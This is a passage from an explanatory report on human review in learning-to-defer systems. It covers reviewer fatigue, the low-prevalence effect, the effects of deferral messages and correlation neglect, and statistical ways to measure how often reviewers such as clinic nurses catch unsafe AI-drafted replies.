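Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from FALCON, a deferral method that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated reviewers first warm up and then tire. If n is the number of cases reviewed so far, accuracy up to the peak is:

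w(n) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(n / n_peak)²

After the peak it is:

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

The reviewer starts at w₀, reaches w_peak after n_peak cases, and then declines towards w_base. The decline is half complete at n_mid, and k sets its steepness. Only deferred cases add to n. The reviewer recovers fully between sessions but not during them. The table compares Turan's curve with two of FALCON's example curves for a session of 100 cases.

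| Cases reviewed | Turan, C = 25 | FALCON, milder example | FALCON, steeper example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

After 80 cases, both FALCON reviewers are still right more than half the time, while Turan's reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. The two models would therefore lead to quite different limits on queue length. FALCON's warm-up also makes very short queues slightly worse, because the reviewer never reaches peak accuracy.

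FALCON counts the cases a reviewer has handled and uses that count and the new case's features to decide whether to defer. A hard image might go to a fresh reviewer but not to a tired one. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than existing deferral methods for any given share of cases decided automatically. But the simulated reviewers in the tests followed the same type of fatigue curve as those in training, so the results show what a system could gain if real fatigue takes this form.

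*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) avoids choosing a form. Its system learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session, and can also use the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The false-alarm rate therefore rose from 17% to 28%. Turan's reviewer can tire only by missing more, but more false alarms would also add work. With an 11-point rise, nurses would rewrite about 200 more good drafts in the clinic's two deferred bands.

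The researchers also found that accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session for nine people labelling simple photographs, although all nine had passed the attention checks. They used the accuracy curves of three real annotators to simulate reviewers for an image classifier. Accounting for drift raised the accuracy of the whole system from 90.4% to 93.7% for one annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% for another and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

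Most of this improvement came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback on the reviewer's answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer unexpectedly got worse, but it added at most 0.58 points for the annotator with the sharpest decline. A clinic might therefore get much of the benefit by sending fewer drafts to its nurses at the times of day when they usually do worst.

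A system that tracks a reviewer's recent answers gets those answers only on deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a reviewer who seems tired, it gets no evidence of whether the reviewer has recovered. Anyone estimating a detection curve in live operation has the same problem. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check. Drift can also mean improvement. One of their simulated reviewers gets better with practice, and a system that ignored the change would defer too little to that reviewer later in the session.

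### How common unsafe cases are in the queue

People often miss things that rarely appear, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which participants looked for a target among other objects. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

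Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the usual explanation using signal detection theory. The theory separates an observer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from everything else, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target. Most studies find that rarity changes the criterion and leaves sensitivity about the same. In the simplest version of the theory, with sensitivity d′ and criterion c, the two rates are:

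detection = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising the criterion c lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. For illustration, a reviewer with d′ = 2.5 who misses 30% of targets, as in the 1% condition, has a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Lowering c until the reviewer misses only 7% raises the false-alarm rate to about 15%.

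Deferral raises the proportion of unsafe cases among those the reviewer sees. In the clinic's whole inbox, 2% of drafts are unsafe, compared with 8% in the two deferred bands together and 20% in the high band alone. Given the low-prevalence effect, nurses reading the deferred queue should stop a larger share of the unsafe drafts they read, and of the safe ones, than they would if they read the whole inbox. In Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, Jeremy Wolfe summarised the effect on missed targets as "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". The article adds that searches for common objects produce far more false positives.

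A curve measured on the whole inbox would therefore underestimate both detection and false alarms in the queue, and one measured on a test set where half the drafts are unsafe would probably overestimate both. Changing the threshold also moves the curve. If the clinic adds the medium band to a queue that held only the high band, the share of unsafe drafts falls from 20% to 8%, and nurses may become less suspicious of the high-scoring drafts they were already reading.

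Whether greater suspicion is good depends on how much harm misses and false alarms cause. If 8% of drafts in a queue are unsafe, and each miss causes a loss of 100 units and each false alarm a loss of 3, switching from the strict criterion to the relaxed one lowers the average loss per draft from 2.5 units to 1.0. If each false alarm instead causes a loss of 50 units, as wrongly refusing a customer might, the same switch raises the average loss from 3.5 to 7.6.

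Attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect show the same trade-off. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people detect more rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

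The effect may be weaker in a deferral queue than in a laboratory because it seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying immature blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told whether their answers were right. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time, removing feedback reverses the effect, and people count more items as members of a category as its members become rarer. This reversal would fit the result in *Too Much of the Same*, where participants were less accurate on whichever class was more common. A nurse who approves the ibuprofen reply may never learn about the bleed, so she gets little of the feedback that produces the effect in experiments.

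A queue can also contain many unsafe cases while each kind of error stays rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if 8% of the drafts in the clinic's queue are unsafe, a reply that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin might appear only once in several thousand drafts. Nurses could detect more errors on average and still miss most of the rare ones.

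### Recommendations and deferral messages

Deferral systems differ in what they show the reviewer. Some show the model's recommendation or risk score, others indicate only that the model was unsure, and some send the case with no explanation.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how physicians respond to dangerous recommendations. They placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, could revise the doses, and said whether they would stop the recommendation if it were about to be carried out automatically. Four of the six recommendations were safe,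 and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, which also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Senior colleagues would probably have caught many of the unsafe recommendations referred to them, but physicians also asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations. Counting every request as a stop would therefore raise the false-alarm rate too.

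These rates come from an experiment in which a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 8% were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, about four in five of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. The detection rate may also be higher than on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers say could inflate the stopping rate. The physicians also had no time pressure and had already chosen their own doses.

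Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians showed that they looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but did not pay more attention to its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They may have recognised the errors by comparing the recommended dose with the one they had just prescribed. The nurse then tried to change each physician's decision about one unsafe recommendation, and two junior physicians who had stopped the recommendation agreed to let it through.

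Many simulations assume that when a system withholds a recommendation and says so, people decide exactly as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens in that case. In the study, 259 clinicians treated hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For the last six, one randomly assigned group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the system hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place.

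The table covers only the conditions for which the system judged its prediction potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld with a deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding those predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still detected only 58% of the patients who needed treatment, the same share as when they saw the wrong predictions. They detected 69% when working alone, so an evaluator who assumed that deferral restores unaided performance would have overestimated detection by 11 percentage points.

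A stricter criterion doesn't explain this well, because it would also have reduced unneeded treatments, which stayed about the same. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though the survey made them confirm that it was not. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other possible causes. The cases without AI always came first, so order could account for part of the difference.

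Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. That suggests practice might help, but the groups also differed in age, sex and profession, and the study was too small to compare them formally.

Deferral messages can also improve detection. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) showed 198 people photographs from motion-activated cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. The model had deferred all the photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its own guess was right on exactly half. Each participant judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions. The researchers report two of the four accuracies, and the other two can be calculated from the averages they report.

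| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.6% |
| Both | about 59% |

Participants did best when they knew that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. The researchers think participants may have taken the deferral message as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Seeing the prediction helped by 5.1 points when it was right and hurt by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

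The deferral message had opposite effects in these two studies, perhaps because of what people were asked. In the camera study, the model deferred on the only question, so the message could not suggest an answer. Jabbour and colleagues' system deferred on some causes of illness while still showing predictions for others, so clinicians could infer something from the missing predictions. A system that drafts a reply and marks one sentence as uncertain would be closer to the hospital experiment, and a nurse might read the unmarked sentences less carefully. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their result to hold for every dataset or group of users.

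### When reviewers resist a bad output and when they follow it

The physicians in Festor and colleagues' experiment resisted most of the bad recommendations, while many people in the other two experiments followed wrong predictions. There is also evidence that people resist some wrong recommendations in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. According to Bondi and colleagues' summary, the score changed what staff did, but they recognised its mistakes in many cases.

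These results conflict less than they seem to, because some errors were easier to recognise than others. People seem to follow a wrong output mainly when they have little evidence of their own against it. An experienced physician can tell that a dose is far outside the normal range, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were right only 62% of the time without help, and participants in the camera study did no better than chance on the photographs that the model got wrong. In the camera study, people's agreement with the model rose by 11.6 percentage points after they saw its prediction if they were unsure of their own answer, but by only 4.5 points if they were confident.

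This is a problem for deferral because systems often defer the cases that are hard to judge. If reviewers also find those cases hard, a displayed prediction will influence them most where it is least reliable. The effect's size will differ between queues. A nurse who sees "low risk" beside the ibuprofen draft may be more likely to rely on the label if she has not just read the medication list.

Committing to an answer before seeing the model's output might also help people resist that output. Festor and colleagues' physicians answered first and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians did not, but the studies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether answering first helps.

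### When the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes

Reviewers help least when they fail on the same cases as the model. In the camera study, without seeing the model's predictions, participants were right on 66.3% of the deferred photographs that the model had classified correctly. On those it had got wrong, where the system most needed help, they were right on 50.5%, only slightly better than chance.

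Overall accuracy does not show how well reviewers do on deferred cases. Across the larger set of photographs that the researchers used to design the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. On the deferred photographs, participants who received no message were right only 58.4% of the time. The two human figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different people and the researchers deliberately included many model errors. Still, anyone who expected reviewers to be right 96% of the time on the deferred photographs would have greatly overestimated their accuracy.

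The detection curve can also rise because people and the model make the same mistakes, if the unsafe cases that people find hard to recognise also get low scores from the model. FiFAR can reproduce this through the weight that the model's score has in its simulated analysts' decisions.

Reviewers who see the model's prediction may also treat it as independent confirmation when they and the model rely on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the benefit of AI assistance as the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that information badly. They focus on one such error, correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent.

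Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, develop this into a formula. The strength of the person's evidence is τ_H and that of the AI's evidence is τ_A, and either of them alone would be right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)). The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap, their accuracy is:

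Φ((τ_H + τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A)))

The table applies this to a person who would be right 80% of the time alone.

| Overlap, λ | Accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time | Accuracy with an AI that is right 72% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.3% | 84.9% |
| 0.5 | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| 0.9 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The gain from an equally accurate AI almost disappears as the overlap grows, because the AI has less to add. Equal weighting is still correct in that column, since the two sources are equally good even when they overlap. In the last column, the person also gives too much weight to the weaker source. At an overlap of 0.9, they do slightly worse than they would alone, because they count the shared evidence twice and get very little new evidence.

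Kong and colleagues show that, for a person who ignores overlap completely, a weak AI can reduce accuracy only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is the person's trust in the AI, with 1 meaning full trust. Lower trust reduces the damage from double counting, but it also wastes good advice. They therefore recommend training AI systems to supply what people miss, which could improve joint decisions even if the AI became no more accurate.

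The estimates of overlap and trust come from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions, saw a response from an older AI model (GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b), and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but they gave the AI's response only about 29% of the weight it deserved. People who saw GPT-4o's responses reached 85.1% accuracy, while the model alone would have reached 88.4%.

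At that level of trust, a weak AI could harm people who ignored the overlap only if they already had more than about 86% of its evidence. The estimated overlap was about 20% for mathematics, 4% for physics and close to zero for moral reasoning, and the data also ruled out the possibility that people ignored it completely. Double counting was therefore a minor problem in ChatBench, and people lost more accuracy by rejecting GPT-4o's correct answers. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they switched to its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right switched 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than people's own choices, probably because people could read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

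## Measuring the detection curve

To measure how often its nurses recognise unsafe drafts, a clinic has to know which drafts were unsafe, including those the nurses approved. Its ordinary records rarely show which approved drafts were unsafe, and they contain no reviews of drafts that scored below the threshold.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records estimates how often an outcome occurs among the cases a person selected, which may differ from how often it occurs overall.

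The problem is worse when the person knew things that the records leave out, as a judge may after seeing a defendant in court. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data may then narrow the answer only to a range. To get a single answer, the paper assumes that having a label is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. The ordinary records of a clinic with a fixed threshold don't meet the second assumption, because a draft scored 0.05 has no chance of review.

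### How missing labels inflate detection

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example from cancer screening in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few with a normal scan do.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
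| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsies in the second row represent 400 patients, so the 5 missed cancers represent about 50. Scaling up both rows gives 67 detections among 117 cancers, or 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%. A clinic would overestimate its nurses' detection rate in the same way if it investigated most of the drafts they stopped but only a tenth of those they approved, and didn't correct for the difference.

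The correction assumes that the patients who had a biopsy were typical of their row. If the doctors mainly chose second-row patients who had symptoms, there would be fewer than 50 missed cancers and the detection rate would be above 57%.

In some fields, missed cases are eventually discovered. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* counts cancers that appear between screening rounds as misses, and reports that two independent readers together detected 78.6% of cancers. Without that follow-up, the only known cancers would be those the readers found, and their detection rate would appear to be 100%. Most clinics could not trace a patient's bleed back to a message in the same way, so they have to create the missing labels themselves.

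### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure the detection curve is to plant cases whose answers are known. Airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. The system records whether the screener reports it, then immediately shows the screener whether the threat was artificial.

A clinic could take safe drafts, insert known errors such as a wrong dose, and run the altered drafts through the model to get their risk scores. It would then mix them into the queue and intercept any that the nurses approved. The share that the nurses caught at each score is an estimate of d(s).

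In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than they caught of the planted threats. Hit rates on planted threats were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overestimated how many real items the screeners would find.

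Some planted threats are too easy to detect because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag.

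The result can also depend on which errors are planted. In the covert tests, the odds of finding the hardest items were about an eighth of the odds of finding the easiest. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Every system would probably have scored lower on a test with more deletions. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A clinic could plant errors copied from its own past incidents, but these would include only errors that someone had noticed.

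Planted errors don't measure how many real drafts are unsafe or how often reviewers raise false alarms. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. To estimate baseline detection, the clinic would have to plant errors in drafts that skip the queue and make sure it could retrieve those drafts. Frequent planting also makes unsafe drafts more common, which may itself improve detection.

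### Independent second review

Two people can also review the same real drafts without seeing each other's decisions. If the unsafe drafts that the second reviewer finds are a fair sample of all the unsafe drafts, the share of them that the first reviewer also found estimates the first reviewer's detection rate. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Since work by Eick and colleagues, software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

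Suppose the first reviewer finds n₁ unsafe drafts, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same drafts. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's formula, which reduces bias in small samples, to estimate the total:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If a nurse and a pharmacist each find 50 unsafe drafts, with 41 in common, the estimated total is 61. Each reviewer then appears to detect 82% of unsafe drafts. The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 58 to 64, which seems precise.

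But 100 unsafe drafts could easily produce the same counts. Suppose 50 have an obvious error that each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 50 have a subtle error that each catches 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer will catch 50 drafts, 41 of which the other also catches. Each reviewer's true detection rate is 50%. The formula fails even though the reviewers worked independently, because both mostly catch the obvious errors, and the confidence interval doesn't allow for this.

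This positive dependence makes the estimated total too low and the estimated detection rate too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work saying that nobody can directly test the method's assumptions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two are dependent requires a third. A clinic can reduce the bias by making separate estimates for different kinds of error, if it can tell in advance which kinds are hard to detect.

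False alarms bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If the pharmacist wrongly flags ten safe drafts and the clinic counts them as unsafe, the nurse will appear to have missed ten errors, so someone has to check every flag. The clinic should also record which drafts both reviewers flagged. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for inspectors who report only their separate totals, but notes that joint counts should make the estimates more precise.

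### Random audits

Neither method measures how many unsafe drafts never reach the queue. The clinic can estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of the low-scoring drafts. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software failures, used such an audit to check how many relevant reports its first filter had removed. Reviewers confirmed 264 failures among the reports that passed the filter and found four more in a sample of 600 excluded reports. Extrapolating from that sample gives about 45 missed failures, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111, so the filter kept between 70% and 95% of the failures.

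The auditor has to be much more thorough than an ordinary reviewer. If a nurse reads 1,000 low-scoring drafts and stops three unsafe ones, there may have been only three, or there may have been five and she detected 60% of them, or ten and she detected 30%. Ordinary review measures only the product of risk and detection, p(s)d(s). To separate the two, the auditor has to establish the right answer for every draft in the sample, for instance by checking it against the patient's full record.

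Measuring detection at low scores takes far less work with planted errors than with random audits. In the clinic's low band, 0.5% of drafts are unsafe, so nurses would have to read about 4,000 randomly chosen drafts to encounter 20 unsafe ones.

The clinic can also correct the inflated detection rate in the queue by auditing drafts that nurses have approved. But when misses are rare, the corrected rate can depend on one or two cases. Cronin and Vickers show how their corrected detection rate changes if the 40 biopsies in patients with normal scans find fewer cancers.

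| Cancers found in 40 biopsies | Corrected detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Each missed cancer in the sample stands for ten in the full group, so chance could easily move the estimate by 20 points. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published work. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported 100% sensitivity after correction, but one more miss would have lowered that to 70%. Auditing more of the approved drafts helps because it finds more of the misses.

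### Comparing cases just above and below the threshold

A draft scored 0.099 is almost the same as one scored 0.101, but with a threshold of 0.10 only the second goes to a nurse. If harm falls abruptly at the threshold, deferral is probably the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, and *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* applies it to deferral.

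Suppose 10% of drafts near the threshold are unsafe, baseline detection is 30% and nurses detect 60%. Just below the threshold, 7% of drafts will cause harm (0.10 × 0.70). Just above it, 4% will (0.10 × 0.40). The drop of three percentage points equals the risk multiplied by the lift:

drop in harm = p(s)(d(s) − b(s))

Dividing the 3-point drop by the 10% risk gives a lift of 30 percentage points. Planted errors alone would not give this lift, because they estimate detection in the queue but not the baseline. However, with 500 drafts on each side, the 95% interval would be about 0.2 to 5.8 points for the drop, and so about 2 to 58 points for the lift.

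The method assumes that, apart from deferral, expected outcomes change smoothly with the score. That assumption would fail if the software also began showing a warning at 0.10, or if staff could move a draft's score across that threshold. The clinic also has to record harm in the same way on both sides of the threshold, perhaps using hospital admissions. If it learned about unsafe drafts only from nurses, it would count more of them just above the threshold, and deferral would appear to cause harm.

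The result applies only near the threshold. It doesn't show what nurses do with drafts scored 0.60, or what would happen if the clinic lowered the threshold to 0.05. The framework also assumes that deferring one case does not affect the outcome of another, which would be false if a longer queue tired the nurses.

When the evaluator has the model's own decisions on deferred cases and knows the correct answers, a simpler method is to compare the reviewer's accuracy with the model's across the whole queue, as in the river study. This works only if the model's decision would have taken effect without deferral.

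### Fitting a curve to hits and misses

Suppose nurses catch 14 of 20 planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 70%, but a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. With p̂ as the observed rate, n as the number of planted errors and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If nurses caught 14 of 20 cases, the interval for their detection rate would be 48% to 85%. In the three-band clinic, if the detection rate were the same in both deferred bands, the value of deferral would be about 900 units at the lower end of that interval and 6,800 at the upper end. If nurses caught 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to 63%–76%.

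Planting twenty errors at each of many scores would be a lot of work, so it helps to fit one curve to all the results. Engineers do this when they test methods for finding cracks in metal parts. They inspect pieces with cracks of known sizes, record whether each crack was found, and fit a curve for the probability of detection against crack size. They often report the size at which the lower 95% confidence bound reaches 90% detection, which is stricter than using the size at which the curve itself reaches 90%.

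For the clinic, the risk score takes the place of crack size. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of detection change in a straight line with the score:

log(d(s) / (1 − d(s))) = α + βs

It finds the values of α and β that make the observed hits and misses most probable. If yᵢ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, these are the values that maximise:

Σ [yᵢ log d(sᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − d(sᵢ))]

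The table shows an invented test with 100 planted errors. The fitted values are α = −0.95 and β = 6.1.

| Risk score | Planted errors caught | Fitted detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 of 20 | 42% | 26% to 59% |
| 0.20 | 12 of 20 | 57% | 44% to 68% |
| 0.30 | 14 of 20 | 71% | 60% to 80% |
| 0.40 | 16 of 20 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| 0.50 | 18 of 20 | 89% | 76% to 96% |

At a score of 0.30, the interval narrows from 48%–85% to 60%–80% because the fit also uses the other 80 results. The 95% interval for β is 2.6 to 9.6, so a flat curve fits these data poorly.

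The fitted curve reaches 90% detection at a score of 0.52, but its lower confidence bound (one-sided, as engineers usually calculate it) doesn't reach 90% until about 0.76. The clinic planted no errors with scores above 0.50, so at 0.76 it would be relying entirely on the curve's assumed shape. If nurses sometimes miss even obvious errors, the clinic should add a lapse rate to the curve, as in the psychometric function.

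The intervals also assume that the 100 results are independent. If one nurse handled most of the planted errors, the clinic would learn little about the other nurses. Buser and colleagues fitted a similar regression to their covert tests, allowing for repeated tests of the same screener and for differences in item type and test difficulty. The clinic could estimate its false-alarm curve with the same method, using drafts that a thorough check has shown to be safe.

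### What measurements by score have found

The largest measurements come from medical imaging, where archives often contain a clinician's reading of every image. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, used such archives to build CoDoC, a system that decides whether to accept a model's diagnosis or defer to a clinician. For each case, they had the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer. At each score, they estimated how often clinicians were right about patients with and without the disease, smoothing the data so that a few unusual cases would not determine the result. CoDoC defers at the scores where clinicians are expected to do better than the model.

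One test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka. Everyone had a laboratory test for tuberculosis whatever their X-ray showed, so the missing-label problem did not arise. Radiologists detected 89.4% of cases and cleared 62.4% of people without the disease. The table shows how CoDoC changed the results of five commercial AI systems.

| AI system | Detection, AI alone | Detection, with deferral | Healthy people cleared, AI alone | Healthy people cleared, with deferral |
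|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

For the first three systems, deferral significantly reduced false alarms without a meaningful loss of detection, even though the radiologists were less accurate overall than any of the AI systems. For systems 4 and 5, the two most accurate, deferral reduced false alarms but also caused a larger loss of detection, and the researchers found no significant improvement.

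They then checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped these two systems. They let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and tuned it on the test data, which should make its results look better than they would be in practice. Even this rule barely improved on the AI alone. They could not use the score to identify a group of X-rays on which the radiologists were sufficiently better than either system. A rule that also used other information, such as image features, might still identify one.

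The breast-screening results in the same paper suggest how much labels can affect measured detection rates. In the British data, which included 39 months of follow-up, the first reader detected 62.7% of cancers. In one American dataset, where a cancer counted only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days, readers detected 96.7%. A missed cancer would rarely lead to a biopsy that soon, so missing labels probably explain part of the gap. The American readers also raised more false alarms, which would have increased their detection rate. All these results are retrospective and assume that clinicians read the images without seeing the AI's output.

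*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors with AI models on ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. About 14 of the 66 doctors assessed each examination, and laboratory analysis of tissue gave the correct diagnosis. Both doctors and models made more mistakes when the model was less certain, but the model's accuracy fell faster, so below some level of certainty the doctors did better. Referring those cases to doctors improved the combined results, but referring too many made them worse.

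This curve differs from a detection curve because it plots results against the model's certainty rather than its risk score. A model that gives one tumour a 10% chance of being malignant and another a 90% chance is equally certain about both. Doctors might easily recognise a cancer that the model scored at 90% and miss one that it scored at 10%, but a plot against certainty would average the two. To estimate d(s) from such data, a clinic has to plot results for unsafe cases separately, against the risk score.

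Other studies measure what people do when they can see the AI's prediction. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study of radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information and did not account for its overlap with their own. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

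In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) then developed an approach they call sufficient-statistic. It measures just enough about people's performance to predict how a policy would turn out, without modelling how they think. They tested it on online fact-checking. The plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 people to assess eight claims under each of several ways of presenting information. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people together with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the right cases. The approach also accurately predicted the results of policies that the researchers had not used to build it,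 which is a much stronger test than fitting past data.

A model can be calibrated to human data and still contain no measurement of detection. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) estimates how accurate an AI system must be for nurses to use it safely. Its nine data points on reliance record how often online workers agreed with an AI model's predictions of whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The main model then assumes:

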